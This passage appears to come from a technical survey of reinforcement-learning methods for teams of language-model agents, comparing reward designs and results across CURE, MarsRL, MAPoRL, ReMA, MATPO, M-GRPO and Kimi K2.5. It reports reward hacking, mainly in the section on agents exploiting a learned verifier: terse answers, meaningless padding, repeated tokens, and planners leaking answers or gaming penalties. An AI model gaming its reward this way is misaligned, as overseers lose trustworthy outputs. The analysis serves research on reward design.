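| | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected local reward | 0.95 | 0.70 |
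| Share of faulty programs exposed | 10% | 50% |
| Team's success rate | $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.54$ | $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.70$ |
| Tester's total with $\alpha = 1$ | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Tester's total with $\alpha = 2$ | 2.03 | 2.10 |

With $\alpha = 1$, training pushes the tester toward easy tests, which raise its total reward by 0.09 but lower the team's success rate by 16 percentage points. Hard tests give the tester a higher total reward once $\alpha$ exceeds $0.25/0.16 \approx 1.6$, but a larger $\alpha$ also brings back more of the noise that the local reward was meant to reduce. In AT-GRPO's coding team, a larger weight on the team reward would not help the tester at all, because that reward cancels out at any weight.

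AT-GRPO's Sudoku reward has a similar weakness. The agent that chooses the moves earns 0.1 for a valid format, 0.1 for a grid without duplicates, and 0.8 times the share of all cells that it has just filled. On a 4×4 grid with ten empty cells, an agent that fills all ten but creates a duplicate earns $0.1 + 0.8 \times 10/16 = 0.6$. An agent that fills only four cells, all correctly, earns $0.2 + 0.8 \times 4/16 = 0.4$. Neither has solved the puzzle, so the team reward is 0 for both, and the faulty grid gets the higher advantage. A correct full grid earns 1.7 including the team reward, well above either of these. The weakness did no visible harm in the experiments, where the trained teams solved at least 99% of the puzzles.

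### CURE rewards tests that catch wrong programs

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a tester earns its reward too easily. Their method, CURE, trains one model as both coder and tester. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the training software runs every program on every test. A program's reward is the number of the task's known tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes all of them.

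The reward for a written test depends on which programs pass it:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail the test} & \text{if every correct program passes it,} \\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass the test} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The simpler alternative gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass and 0 to the rest. With three correct and five wrong programs, the two rules could give these rewards:

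| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple rule | CURE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and demanding | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Valid but too easy | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong expected output | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 | −2 |

Wang and colleagues derived their rule from the way the finished system uses its tests. It writes several programs and keeps the one that passes the most written tests. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a written test is valid, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a valid test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes an invalid one. They assume that a correct program passes every valid test and no invalid one. On average, each test then gives a correct program a lead over a wrong one of

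$$\mu = p_u - \big[p_u\,p_{01} + (1-p_u)\,p_{00}\big] = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, adding tests makes the right choice more likely. With $m$ tests, the probability of preferring the wrong program is at most about $e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. CURE's reward estimates $\mu$ for each test, whereas the simple rule estimates only $p_u$.

Wrong programs did pass tests more often under the simple rule than under CURE's rule. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, they passed valid tests 42.2% of the time under the simple rule and 36.5% under CURE's. They passed invalid tests 14.7% and 9.1% of the time, respectively.

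The table gives the averages over five coding benchmarks before and after training with CURE, in percent.

| Base model | Valid tests | Single program correct | Best of 16 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, with long reasoning | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 |

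The tester improved far more than the coder. For the two Qwen2.5 models, better tests also improved selection among 16 programs by about nine points. The Qwen3 model's selection improved by less than two points, although its tests improved by 26 points.

CURE has no shared reward, and the outcome of choosing among the 16 programs never enters the training. The local reward serves the team because Wang and colleagues derived it from what the team needs from a test. It also requires less information than AT-GRPO's tester reward, since it needs known tests but no reference solution. They did not compare it with a shared reward. (Zhao, Hu and colleagues give 22.8% as the untrained 7B model's score on CodeContests in their comparison with CURE. In Wang and colleagues' results, that figure belongs to the coding version of the model, and the right one is 21.2%.)

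### MarsRL grades each role against the known answer

*MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) also does not use a shared reward. Its team has a solver, a verifier that looks for errors, and a corrector that revises the answer if the verifier finds one. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, plays all three roles. The solver and the corrector each get a positive reward if their own answer is right and a negative one if it is wrong. The verifier's reward depends on whether its verdict is right.

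| Solver's answer | Verifier | Corrector's answer | Shared reward would be | Solver | Verifier | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | none | 1 | + | + | none |
| wrong | objects | right | 1 | − | + | + |
| right | objects | right | 1 | + | − | + |
| wrong | accepts | none | 0 | − | − | none |

Liu, Du and colleagues use the case in the third row to argue against a shared reward. The verifier objects to a correct answer, but the corrector still answers correctly, so a shared reward would encourage the mistaken objection.

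Their rule also has a gap, because it grades only the verifier's verdict and not its explanation. A verifier that correctly objects but points to the wrong step earns the full reward, even if its report misleads the corrector. A shared reward would at least sometimes penalize such a report.

The local rewards also make training faster. A rollout can contain five outputs of up to 64,000 tokens each, or 320,000 in total. Each output can be graded without the later ones, so the system starts training on it as soon as the agent finishes it. Grading each output separately also helps with mismatched prompts. MarsRL picks two outputs from one agent and has the next agent write eight responses to each, so every group of eight shares a prompt. The team of agents did best on the competition set AIME2025 when the verifier trained mostly on wrong solutions and the corrector on correctly identified errors.

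Liu, Du and colleagues also trained the model on only some of the roles. The table gives accuracy in percent for the solver alone and for the whole team.

| Roles used in training | AIME2025, solver | AIME2025, team | BeyondAIME, solver | BeyondAIME, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Solver only | 89.5 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Verifier and corrector only | 90.4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
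| All three | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

The abstract reports gains from 86.5 to 93.3% and from 64.9 to 73.8%, but these compare the trained team with the untrained solver working alone. The team itself improved more with training, by 7.7 and 10.5 points. Much of this improvement is in the model itself, since the trained solver scores 91.1 and 70.2% alone and the other two roles add only 2.2 and 3.6 points.

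Training only the verifier and corrector improved the solver more than training only the solver did. Liu, Du and colleagues attribute this to longer reasoning. The solver's average output grew from about 19,000 to 28,000 tokens when only the other two roles were trained, and to about 23,000 when only the solver was trained. Since all the roles share weights, behavior learned in one role can carry over to another.

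The trained verifier and corrector also helped other solvers. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 86.2% on AIME2025 alone, 88.3% when it also acted as its own verifier and corrector, and 91.2% with MarsRL's verifier and corrector. These results show that the verifier and corrector learned useful checking skills from their rewards. But none of the experiments trained the team on a shared reward, so they don't show whether separate rewards work better than a shared one.

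### How MAPoRL rewards a debate

MAPoRL, Park and colleagues' method, still links an agent's reward to the other agents' success. The agents debate over several turns, then decide the team's answer by majority vote. No agent earns a reward for the vote itself.

The rewards come from a verifier, a language model with an extra output layer that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It learned from correct and incorrect answers sampled from its own base model. It judged 91% of answers correctly on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one text follows from another.

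Let $v(s_{t,i})$ be the verifier's score for agent $i$'s answer at turn $t$, with $A$ agents, $T$ turns and a discount factor $\gamma$. The reward for that answer is the expected value of

$$R_{t,i} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}}\left(v(s_{t,i}) + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} v(s_{k,j})\right).$$

Suppose two agents debate for three turns and $\gamma$ is 1. One agent's first answer scores 0.2, and the two agents' scores average 0.7 in the second turn and 0.9 in the third. The first answer's reward is $(0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6$, most of which comes from the later turns. A poor first answer can therefore get a good reward if the discussion improves after it, even if it didn't contribute to the improvement.

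The mix of local and team reward also changes over the debate. In this example, the agent's own current score makes up a third of the reward in the first turn, half in the second, and all of it in the last.

Park and colleagues also define two other versions. One uses only the current score, and the other adds only the agent's own later scores. The appendix describes the training settings in terms of this last version, so it isn't clear which reward produced each result.

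### Why a fixed partner can discourage collaboration

Park and colleagues use the game described earlier, in which players can act alone or contribute to a joint effort, to argue for joint training. They prove their results for a two-turn version. Acting alone earns $R_{\text{ind}}$ in a turn, and contributing earns the smaller reward $R_{\text{col}}$. If both players contribute in the first turn, each earns $R_{\text{syn}}$ in the second. If not, the best choice in the second turn is to act alone.

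Let $\pi$ be the probability that a fixed partner contributes in the first turn. A player who contributes can expect $R_{\text{col}} + \pi R_{\text{syn}} + (1-\pi)R_{\text{ind}}$, and a player who acts alone gets $2R_{\text{ind}}$. Contributing is the better choice if

$$\pi\,(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}) \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}.$$

With rewards of 0.5 for acting alone, 0.3 for contributing and 1 for joint success, contributing earns a player at least as much as acting alone only if its partner contributes at least 40% of the time. If the partner contributes only 20% of the time, contributing earns 0.9 on average and acting alone earns 1.0. Reinforcement learning would then teach the player to act alone, although two contributing players would each earn 1.3.

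If both players adapt, there are two stable outcomes: either both contribute or both act alone. To decide between them, Park and colleagues add a small bonus for random behavior and let it shrink to zero. The players then settle on contributing if

$$R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}.$$

(The paper's main statement swaps $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$ in this expression, but the proof has them in the right order.) In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9, so two adapting players would contribute.

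This condition is stricter than it looks. It can be rearranged as

$$\frac{R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}}{R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}} < \frac{1}{2},$$

which means that adapting players contribute only if contributing would also be the better choice against a partner who contributes half the time. A partner fixed at 70% would therefore teach a player to contribute in all of these games and in some others. The two-turn result supports joint training only when the fixed partner rarely cooperates. Only the longer simulations, with 10 and 20 turns, favour it against more cooperative partners.

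An untrained language model that ignores what its team-mates write may well resemble a partner who rarely cooperates, but Park and colleagues did not test this by training a model against one.

### Extra rewards for persuading and being persuaded

The same game suggests that a larger reward for joint success makes collaboration more likely. Park and colleagues therefore add bonuses and penalties for changes from one turn to the next. The $\alpha$ terms concern the agent's own revision, and the $\beta$ terms the other agents' answers. These $\alpha$ terms are unrelated to AT-GRPO's weight.

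| What changes | Situation before the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own answer | the majority is right | $+\alpha_1$ | $-\alpha_1$ |
| The agent's own answer | the majority is wrong | $+\alpha_0$ | $-\alpha_0$ |
| The majority's answer | the agent is right | $+\beta_1$ | $-\beta_1$ |
| The majority's answer | the agent is wrong | $+\beta_0$ | $-\beta_0$ |

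An agent earns the $\alpha_1$ bonus when a correct majority persuades it, and the $\alpha_0$ bonus when it finds the right answer despite a wrong majority. It earns the $\beta_1$ bonus for persuading others with a right answer, and the $\beta_0$ bonus for a wrong answer that contains something useful to the others.

These rewards carry the risks of any local reward. An agent that is right from the start earns no $\alpha$ bonus, while one that corrects an error does. If the same weights produced both the first and revised answers, this could encourage deliberate early mistakes. MAPoRL reduces the danger by attaching the bonus to the revised answer and training a separate small set of added weights for each turn. The $\beta_0$ bonus can reward errors more directly. If $\beta_0$ is 2 and $\beta_1$ is 0, an agent earns 2 for being wrong just before the majority becomes right and nothing extra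 for being right. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the agent's answer caused the change.

Park and colleagues tested the four incentives one at a time in two-turn debates. For each, they measured how much more often the rewarded change occurred than the penalized one. The paper's labels for these measures don't match its definitions, so the values below, in percentage points, are recomputed from the published shares of each change.

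| Incentive set to 2 | Measure without the incentive | Measure with it |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | 17.57 | 19.24 |
| $\alpha_0$ | 6.81 | 6.78 |
| $\beta_1$ | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| $\beta_0$ | −2.27 | −1.99 |

(The value of 1.61 assumes that a share printed as 0.0686 should be 0.0069, which fits the rest of that row.)

Only $\alpha_1$ had a noticeable effect. Park and colleagues correctly report a 9.5% relative improvement for it, but the incentive mainly taught agents to keep a right answer that the majority shared, rather than making them easier to persuade. When the majority was right, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong fell from 5.3 to 2.7%. The share that changed from wrong to right also fell, but only slightly, from 22.9 to 21.9%.

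The other results are too small to mean much. The measure for $\beta_0$ rose by less than 0.3 points, and the 17.2% improvement the paper reports for $\beta_0$ is actually the change in the measure for $\beta_1$. Park and colleagues also found only modest gains in accuracy in three-turn debates with all the incentives switched on.

### What MAPoRL's agents learned

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained two agents based on Phi-3-mini over three turns and tested with three agents. They trained only the second and third turns, so the first answers still came from the original model. Accuracy rose with each turn on GSM8K and ANLI, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Untrained agents did not improve over the three turns, even with twice as many tokens per answer.

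The numbers are available for agents trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Tested on | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | untrained | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.640 |
| GSM8K | trained on ANLI | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| ANLI | untrained | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| ANLI | trained on GSM8K | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.507 |

At the third turn, agents trained on the other dataset scored 8.0 points higher than untrained agents on GSM8K and 3.9 points higher on ANLI. Part of this gap arose because the untrained agents got worse in that turn. If the untrained agents had stopped after the second turn, the gaps would have been 3.2 and 2.1 points.

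Park and colleagues tested the trained models without debate to find out whether the agents had become better at the tasks. The models scored about the same as the original, so the training had improved how the agents revise answers rather than how well they answer alone. On GSM8K, the original model scored 0.609, the second-turn model 0.604 and the third-turn model 0.611. On ANLI, the scores were 0.451, 0.458 and 0.453.

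The agents may have learned to revise well by following the verifier's scores as much as by weighing one another's arguments. The published prompt for later turns gives the score for each earlier answer and describes the scores as generally reliable, and a habit of following them would also transfer from one dataset to another. However, in one published example selected by the researchers, the agents did more than copy the highest-scored answer. The question was how many limbs a person grows in fifteen days if a new arm grows every three days and a new leg every five. All three first answers were wrong, but two included the correct counts of five arms and three legs. The trained agents all revised their answers to 8, and none of the untrained agents did.

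Park and colleagues did not get the same improvement from imitation. They generated 12,800 debates with untrained agents and used the best 1,280 for supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 11 points, to 0.578 at the second turn and 0.525 at the third. SiriuS and multiagent finetuning improved teams by imitation, but they used several rounds and additional techniques to produce good examples. Park and colleagues acknowledge that much more data might also have helped.

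### Agents that exploit the verifier

A learned verifier can reward answers to questions without known solutions, but agents can exploit its mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Park and colleagues encountered several cases. The agents first learned to write very short answers with hardly any reasoning. When the researchers penalized answers under 50 tokens, agents on ANLI padded their answers with meaningless text. Other agents repeated short sequences of tokens or added stray text after the final answer.

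The researchers responded with a rule for each problem. For example, an answer that repeated a sequence more than three times in a row received a penalty of 10, while the verifier's scores range from 0 to 1. For ANLI, they added a prompt that checks whether an answer contains real reasoning. These measures greatly reduced the problem. The agents had been able to exploit the verifier despite its 91% accuracy, probably because that figure applies to ordinary answers, and training shifts the agents toward whatever the verifier overrates. The rewards in CURE and MarsRL are harder to exploit in this way because they depend on running code or comparing an answer with the known answer.

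### Whether a team needs local rewards

Few experiments compare local, shared and mixed rewards in the same team. In CoSearch, the mixed reward worked best for the ranker. AT-GRPO's detailed rewards contributed little in games and planning, but that comparison did not include coding, where the tester appears to depend entirely on its local reward.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) instead trains every agent on one collective advantage, with no credit for individual agents. It cites earlier experiments with the game StarCraft, in which independent PPO with shared weights and only a team reward matched methods with more elaborate credit assignment. The StarCraft agents could average out the noise over far more episodes than is practical for a language-model team.

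According to *Avalon-M1*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to the team's outcome reward. If all the agents receive the same adjusted reward, none can gain at another's expense. The team could still give up some accuracy to collect the bonus or finish sooner.

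## Training a planner together with the agents it directs

In most of the teams described so far, a fixed workflow sets which agent acts and when. A planner makes these decisions itself. It splits a task into sub-tasks, hands them to workers, reads their replies and writes the final answer. Researchers also call the planner a main agent or an orchestrator, and the workers sub-agents.

Suppose a planner has to find out which of two bridges opened first and who designed it. In one rollout, it makes three calls to a search worker, two for the opening years and then one for the designer. In another, it passes on the whole question in a single call. A worker asked only for one opening year isn't told what the year is for. It may return the right year and still get a low reward because the planner mixed up the two bridges.

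In principle, a shared reward can handle any number of calls. The decision to call a worker is part of the planner's own output, so the log-probability of a rollout with $d$ calls still splits into one term per text:

$$\nabla \log P(\tau) = \nabla \log \pi_{\text{planner}}(\tau_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \nabla \log \pi_{\text{worker}}(\tau_k).$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the planner's text and $\tau_k$ is the worker's text in call $k$. Search results and other tool outputs add nothing to the gradient because the agents' weights don't affect how a tool responds. The practical difficulties are that each call adds noise, the calls within a group are for different sub-tasks, and training software is usually built for batches of a fixed size.

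### ReMA trains one agent at a time

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) begin *ReMA* with a case where the number of calls is fixed. A planner, which they call the meta-thinking agent, writes one plan for a mathematics problem, and a reasoning agent writes the solution. The two agents start from the same model but have separate weights. The training program freezes one agent while it updates the other, then swaps them.

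| Agent | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning agent | right answer | +1 |
| Reasoning agent | wrong answer, in the required box | −0.5 |
| Reasoning agent | wrong answer, no box | −1 |
| Planner | any plan | share of the reasoning agent's sampled solutions that are right |
| Planner | plan contains a boxed answer | penalty of −1 |

Averaging over several solutions makes the planner's reward depend less on the reasoning agent's luck, as MALT's search tree does. The penalty keeps the planner from giving the answer, but it applies only to a boxed answer. The planner could still write out most of the solution, and the reasoning agent could leave the work to the planner.

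Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the planner for agreement rather than correctness, using the share of sampled solutions that gave the most common answer. The planner's instructions became more detailed, but they often included the final answer despite the penalty. Solutions that copy an answer from the plan agree with each other even when the answer is wrong.

Freezing one agent gives the other a stable environment to learn in. Wan and colleagues argue that if no single update lowers the expected reward, a full cycle can't either. Training then ends at a point where neither agent can improve the result by changing alone. The safe branch in Peshkin and colleagues' game is such a point, so the argument doesn't rule out a mediocre team. The argument also assumes idealized updates, while the experiments use REINFORCE++, an ordinary policy-gradient method without a value model.

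The table compares ReMA with two single agents trained by reinforcement learning. One solves the problem directly, and the other writes a plan and then a solution in the same output. The mathematics rows show averages over seven test sets. The judging rows show averages over two test sets in which the model decides which of two responses is better.

| Task and model | Single agent, untrained | Single agent, trained | Single agent with plan, trained | ReMA |
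|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 20.05 | 25.45 | 25.58 | 26.73 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.89 | 33.32 | 35.55 | 36.97 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.24 | 50.48 | 50.84 | 53.09 |
| Judging, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.39 | 67.41 | 67.02 | 68.31 |
| Judging, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.47 | 71.15 | 72.44 | 70.22 |

On mathematics, ReMA's average score was 1.2 to 2.3 points higher than that of the better single agent. Much of this lead depends on a few questions, because the average weights every test set equally and two of the sets are small. With Qwen2.5-7B, ReMA solved three more of AIME24's 30 problems and two more of AMC23's 40 than the single agent with a plan. Those five problems account for 2.1 of the 2.25 points. With Llama-3-8B, four more solved AMC23 problems add more to the average than ReMA's entire lead. The result for Llama-3.1-8B depends on the larger test sets, but in that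 case the trained single agents did worse than the untrained model, and ReMA beat the untrained model by only 1.1 points.

The choice of training questions may also have helped ReMA. In mathematics, it trains on questions that the current team solves 20 to 80% of the time, which are the most informative for a method that compares several attempts. The settings listed for the single agents don't include this filter.

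Wan and colleagues describe ReMA as having the highest average throughout, but it came last of the three trained systems on judging with Qwen2.5-7B. The judging experiments used only one cycle of alternation, so the agents had little chance to adapt to each other. The largest judging gain in the text, 8.49 points, comes from an easier split of the data, in which the same instruction can appear in both the training and test sets. ReMA had the highest average for both models on that split.

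In a separate experiment, the planner had to choose between splitting the problem, rewriting it and passing it on unchanged, and then write its choice in a strict format. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon learned to pass on every problem unchanged, which avoided format penalties. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to use the more complex actions on harder problems.

Wan and colleagues then let the two agents exchange several messages. For this version, the agents first had to be trained on 800 conversations that GPT-4o had adapted from existing solutions. Both roles shared one set of weights and trained at the same time. To stabilize the updates, the researchers averaged the probability ratios of all the tokens in a turn and clipped the average. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55 to 70%, and average accuracy on the seven test sets rose by about 5 points. But the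 method was very sensitive to the limits on message length and the number of turns. With some settings, the agents filled a turn with repetitions or began to send empty messages.

In a test on 133 training problems, a planner and agents that shared weights and were updated simultaneously learned faster than a planner and agents with separate weights and alternating updates. Both versions eventually solved nearly all the problems, so the test only compares how fast they learned. We can't tell whether the shared weights or the simultaneous updates made the difference, because the test changed both together.

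### MATPO passes the planner's advantage to its workers

*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a shared reward to a planner that can call a worker any number of times. Its method, MATPO, uses one Qwen3-14B-base model for both roles. The worker searches the web and reads pages, and the planner receives only a summary. This keeps long and often irrelevant pages out of the planner's prompt.

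The whole team receives one reward:

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}.$$

Accuracy is 1 if a language model judges that the planner's final answer matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise. The format score is the share of tool calls that succeed, weighting the planner and its workers equally. The training program runs the team several times on a question, computes GRPO advantages from the team rewards, and copies each rollout's advantage to every worker call in that rollout. A useless search in a successful rollout therefore gets the same positive advantage as the search that found the answer.

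(One passage describes the advantages as normalized over all planner and worker texts together. The formula and the description of the program use one reward per complete rollout.)

The objective, as Mo and colleagues write it, averages over all the tokens in a rollout. This gives a rollout with eight searches the same total weight as one with two, which would otherwise influence the update far less. But each search in the longer rollout then counts for less, whereas the exact gradient of the team's expected reward gives every search the same weight.

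The training questions come from MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. The three test sets require web research, and scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | Single agent, GRPO | MATPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.16 | 42.60 | 10.44 |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.14 | 33.00 | 2.86 |
| FRAMES | 56.22 | 63.64 | 7.42 |

The 18.38% improvement reported in the abstract is the average relative gain, or 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain is on GAIA-text, which has only 103 questions, so it amounts to about 11 more correct answers. The single agent got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES after 120 training steps, while MATPO kept improving. Mo and colleagues attribute this decline to missing or noisy search results. A planner can respond to a failed search by requesting another one.

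These scores come from two trained systems with different designs, and Mo and colleagues don't report scores for training only one role. Part of the gain may therefore come from keeping web pages out of the planner's prompt rather than from training the roles together.

In their other experiments, the team of agents did better when the worker's prompt repeated the user's original question next to the sub-task. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the paper's text and the chart's legend disagree about which curves show it. The team also did better when the worker ended with a written summary, because its last message might otherwise be an unfinished tool call. In some failed rollouts, the planner noticed a problem in the worker's reply but accepted it anyway. Mo and colleagues suspect that this happens because the planner receives the reply as a user message, which models tend to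 follow.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also trains a planner and its workers with one set of weights, but uses Shapley values to divide the credit between them.

### M-GRPO gives sub-agents their own reward and average

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train the main agent and the sub-agent as separate models, both starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their method is called M-GRPO. The main agent's reward is 0.1 for valid format plus 0.9 for a correct final answer. Each sub-agent call has a reward of its own:

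$$R_{\text{sub}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{judge}}.$$

The middle term copies the correctness of the main agent's answer, and the last is a language model's rating of how well the sub-agent did its sub-task. An output in an invalid format gets 0 for everything.

If the judge's ratings run from 0 to 1, a call in valid format could earn these rewards:

| Judge's rating | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
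|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Within a rollout, the better search always gets a higher reward, unlike in MATPO. But a poor search in a successful rollout still gets a higher reward than a good one in a failed rollout. Hong and colleagues consider the weighting of the shared term against the judge's rating crucial, but neither of their two ablations varies it.

The sub-agent's advantages don't come from the main agent's advantages. Each model has a separate mean and standard deviation, computed from its own rewards. For each question, the program runs the team $K = 8$ times, so the main agent has eight rewards to compare. The number of sub-agent calls varies from rollout to rollout, so the program first brings every rollout to $d = 8$ calls. With $R_{k,i}$ as the reward of call $i$ in rollout $k$, that call's advantage is

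$$A_{k,i} = \frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_{\text{sub}}}{\sigma_{\text{sub}}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{dK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_{k,i},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sub}}$ is the standard deviation of the same 64 rewards.

If a rollout has fewer than eight calls, the program duplicates randomly chosen calls to reach eight, and if it has more, it drops some at random. Hong and colleagues recommend choosing $d$ so that about 99% of rollouts need at most $d$ calls.

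| Calls in the rollout | Adjustment | Average number of times each call counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | add 6 copies | 4 |
| 5 | add 3 copies | 1.6 |
| 8 | none | 1 |
| 10 | drop 2 | 0.8 |

This gives every rollout the same total weight in the sub-agent's update, but a bad search in a failed rollout with two calls counts four times as much as an equally bad one in a failed rollout with eight. The copies add no information because they repeat the same text. The rule also doesn't cover rollouts in which the main agent never calls the sub-agent, since there is nothing to copy.

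Dr. MAS, which also normalizes each agent's rewards separately, counts every call once. Neither method corrects for differences between sub-tasks. In M-GRPO, a search for a well-known date and a search for an obscure one are in the same group of 64, and the easier search is likely to get the higher rating.

The version trained with this alignment worked better than an earlier version without it. But the earlier version also trained on rollouts from outdated policies, so the difference may not come from the alignment.

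In large systems, separate weights have the advantage that the two models can train on different groups of servers. Each model's update needs only its own text and the rewards, so no gradients have to pass between them. The main agent's server writes its rewards to a shared database, and the sub-agent's server reads them from there. This setup needs more hardware, however. The team used 64 GPUs, while the single agent used 32.

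### Moonshot trains the orchestrator and freezes the sub-agents

In these experiments, the planner calls a worker whose role is known in advance. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system whose orchestrator creates sub-agents with different roles and tools during the run, and several can work at once. M-GRPO's averages are harder to apply to a swarm because a sub-agent created for one rollout may have no counterpart in the others.

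Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how the company trained such a system. It calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The aim was speed as well as accuracy, since an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls one after another takes a long time to finish. The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

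The performance term $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents that work at the same time. Without it, the orchestrator tends to fall back on doing everything in sequence. But the parallel term alone would also reward creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards completed sub-tasks.

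An orchestrator could probably still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial sub-tasks. According to Kimi's announcement, Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try parallel work early on, but only the performance term remains at the end.

Moonshot also changed how it measures the length of a run. It now uses critical steps, which count only the steps on the slowest branch of the work. If three sub-agents start together and take 10, 12 and 30 steps, that stage counts as 30 steps rather than 52. Adding sub-agents shortens the run only if they take work away from the slowest one.

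The sub-agents' weights stay frozen throughout, so this isn't joint training. The orchestrator calls the sub-agents as tools that return text. The Prompt Engineering Guide, an online reference, attributes the decision to freeze them to the credit problem and to the instability of training many agents on sparse, noisy rewards. Freezing the sub-agents avoids both problems. It also keeps the varying number of calls from complicating the update, because only the orchestrator's text contributes to it. However, the sub-agents can't learn to handle the kinds of requests that this orchestrator makes.

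Moonshot says K2.5 can run a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can run 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. Zhang, in the survey of trained teams, treats these figures as claims about the deployed systems, which nobody has independently reproduced. The figures don't show whether Moonshot trained K2.6's sub-agents. K2.6 also previews swarms that include agents from other vendors, whose weights Moonshot presumably can't update.

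Zhang divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Moonshot's critical steps favour shorter runs, but they don't directly train the orchestrator to recognise when it has enough evidence.

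### Training the planner, the workers or both

An experiment that trains the planner alone, the workers alone and then both would show how much performance is lost by freezing the workers. Hong and colleagues ran part of this experiment, training both agents together, the main agent alone, and a single agent that handles both planning and search. They tested the systems on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, all of which require research with tools.

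Training both agents gave the highest rewards, training only the main agent came second, and the single agent came last. Throughout the second stage, training both agents also gave better test results than training only the main agent. Hong and colleagues averaged the test results over three runs of each trained system but published them only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely.

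Training has two stages, an easy one for learning the output format and a hard one for learning to work together. The frozen sub-agent had already trained in the first stage, so the experiment measures the benefit of continuing to train it. A sub-agent that keeps training also learns from the judge's ratings, so the gain from training both agents may come partly from this feedback rather than from the shared result. It also isn't clear whether the single agent in the comparison had the reasoning tool that the main agent could use.

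Other researchers train only the worker. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search agent called s3 that serves a frozen answering model. The search agent's reward is the difference that its documents make to the answer:

$$R = \text{accuracy with s3's documents} - \text{accuracy with ordinary retrieval}.$$

When accuracy on a question is either 0 or 1, s3's reward is 1 only if ordinary retrieval leads to a wrong answer and its own search leads to a right one. The reward is 0 if both lead to a right answer and −1 if s3's search turns a right answer into a wrong one. Another system in the survey rewards its searcher only if a stronger frozen model can answer correctly from the documents the searcher found. This reward favors evidence that another model can use over evidence that suits the searcher's own tendencies.

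A frozen answering model also makes the worker's reward easier to interpret, because the answerer's skill doesn't change during training. But the answering model never learns to make better use of what the searcher finds, a limitation similar to Moonshot's.

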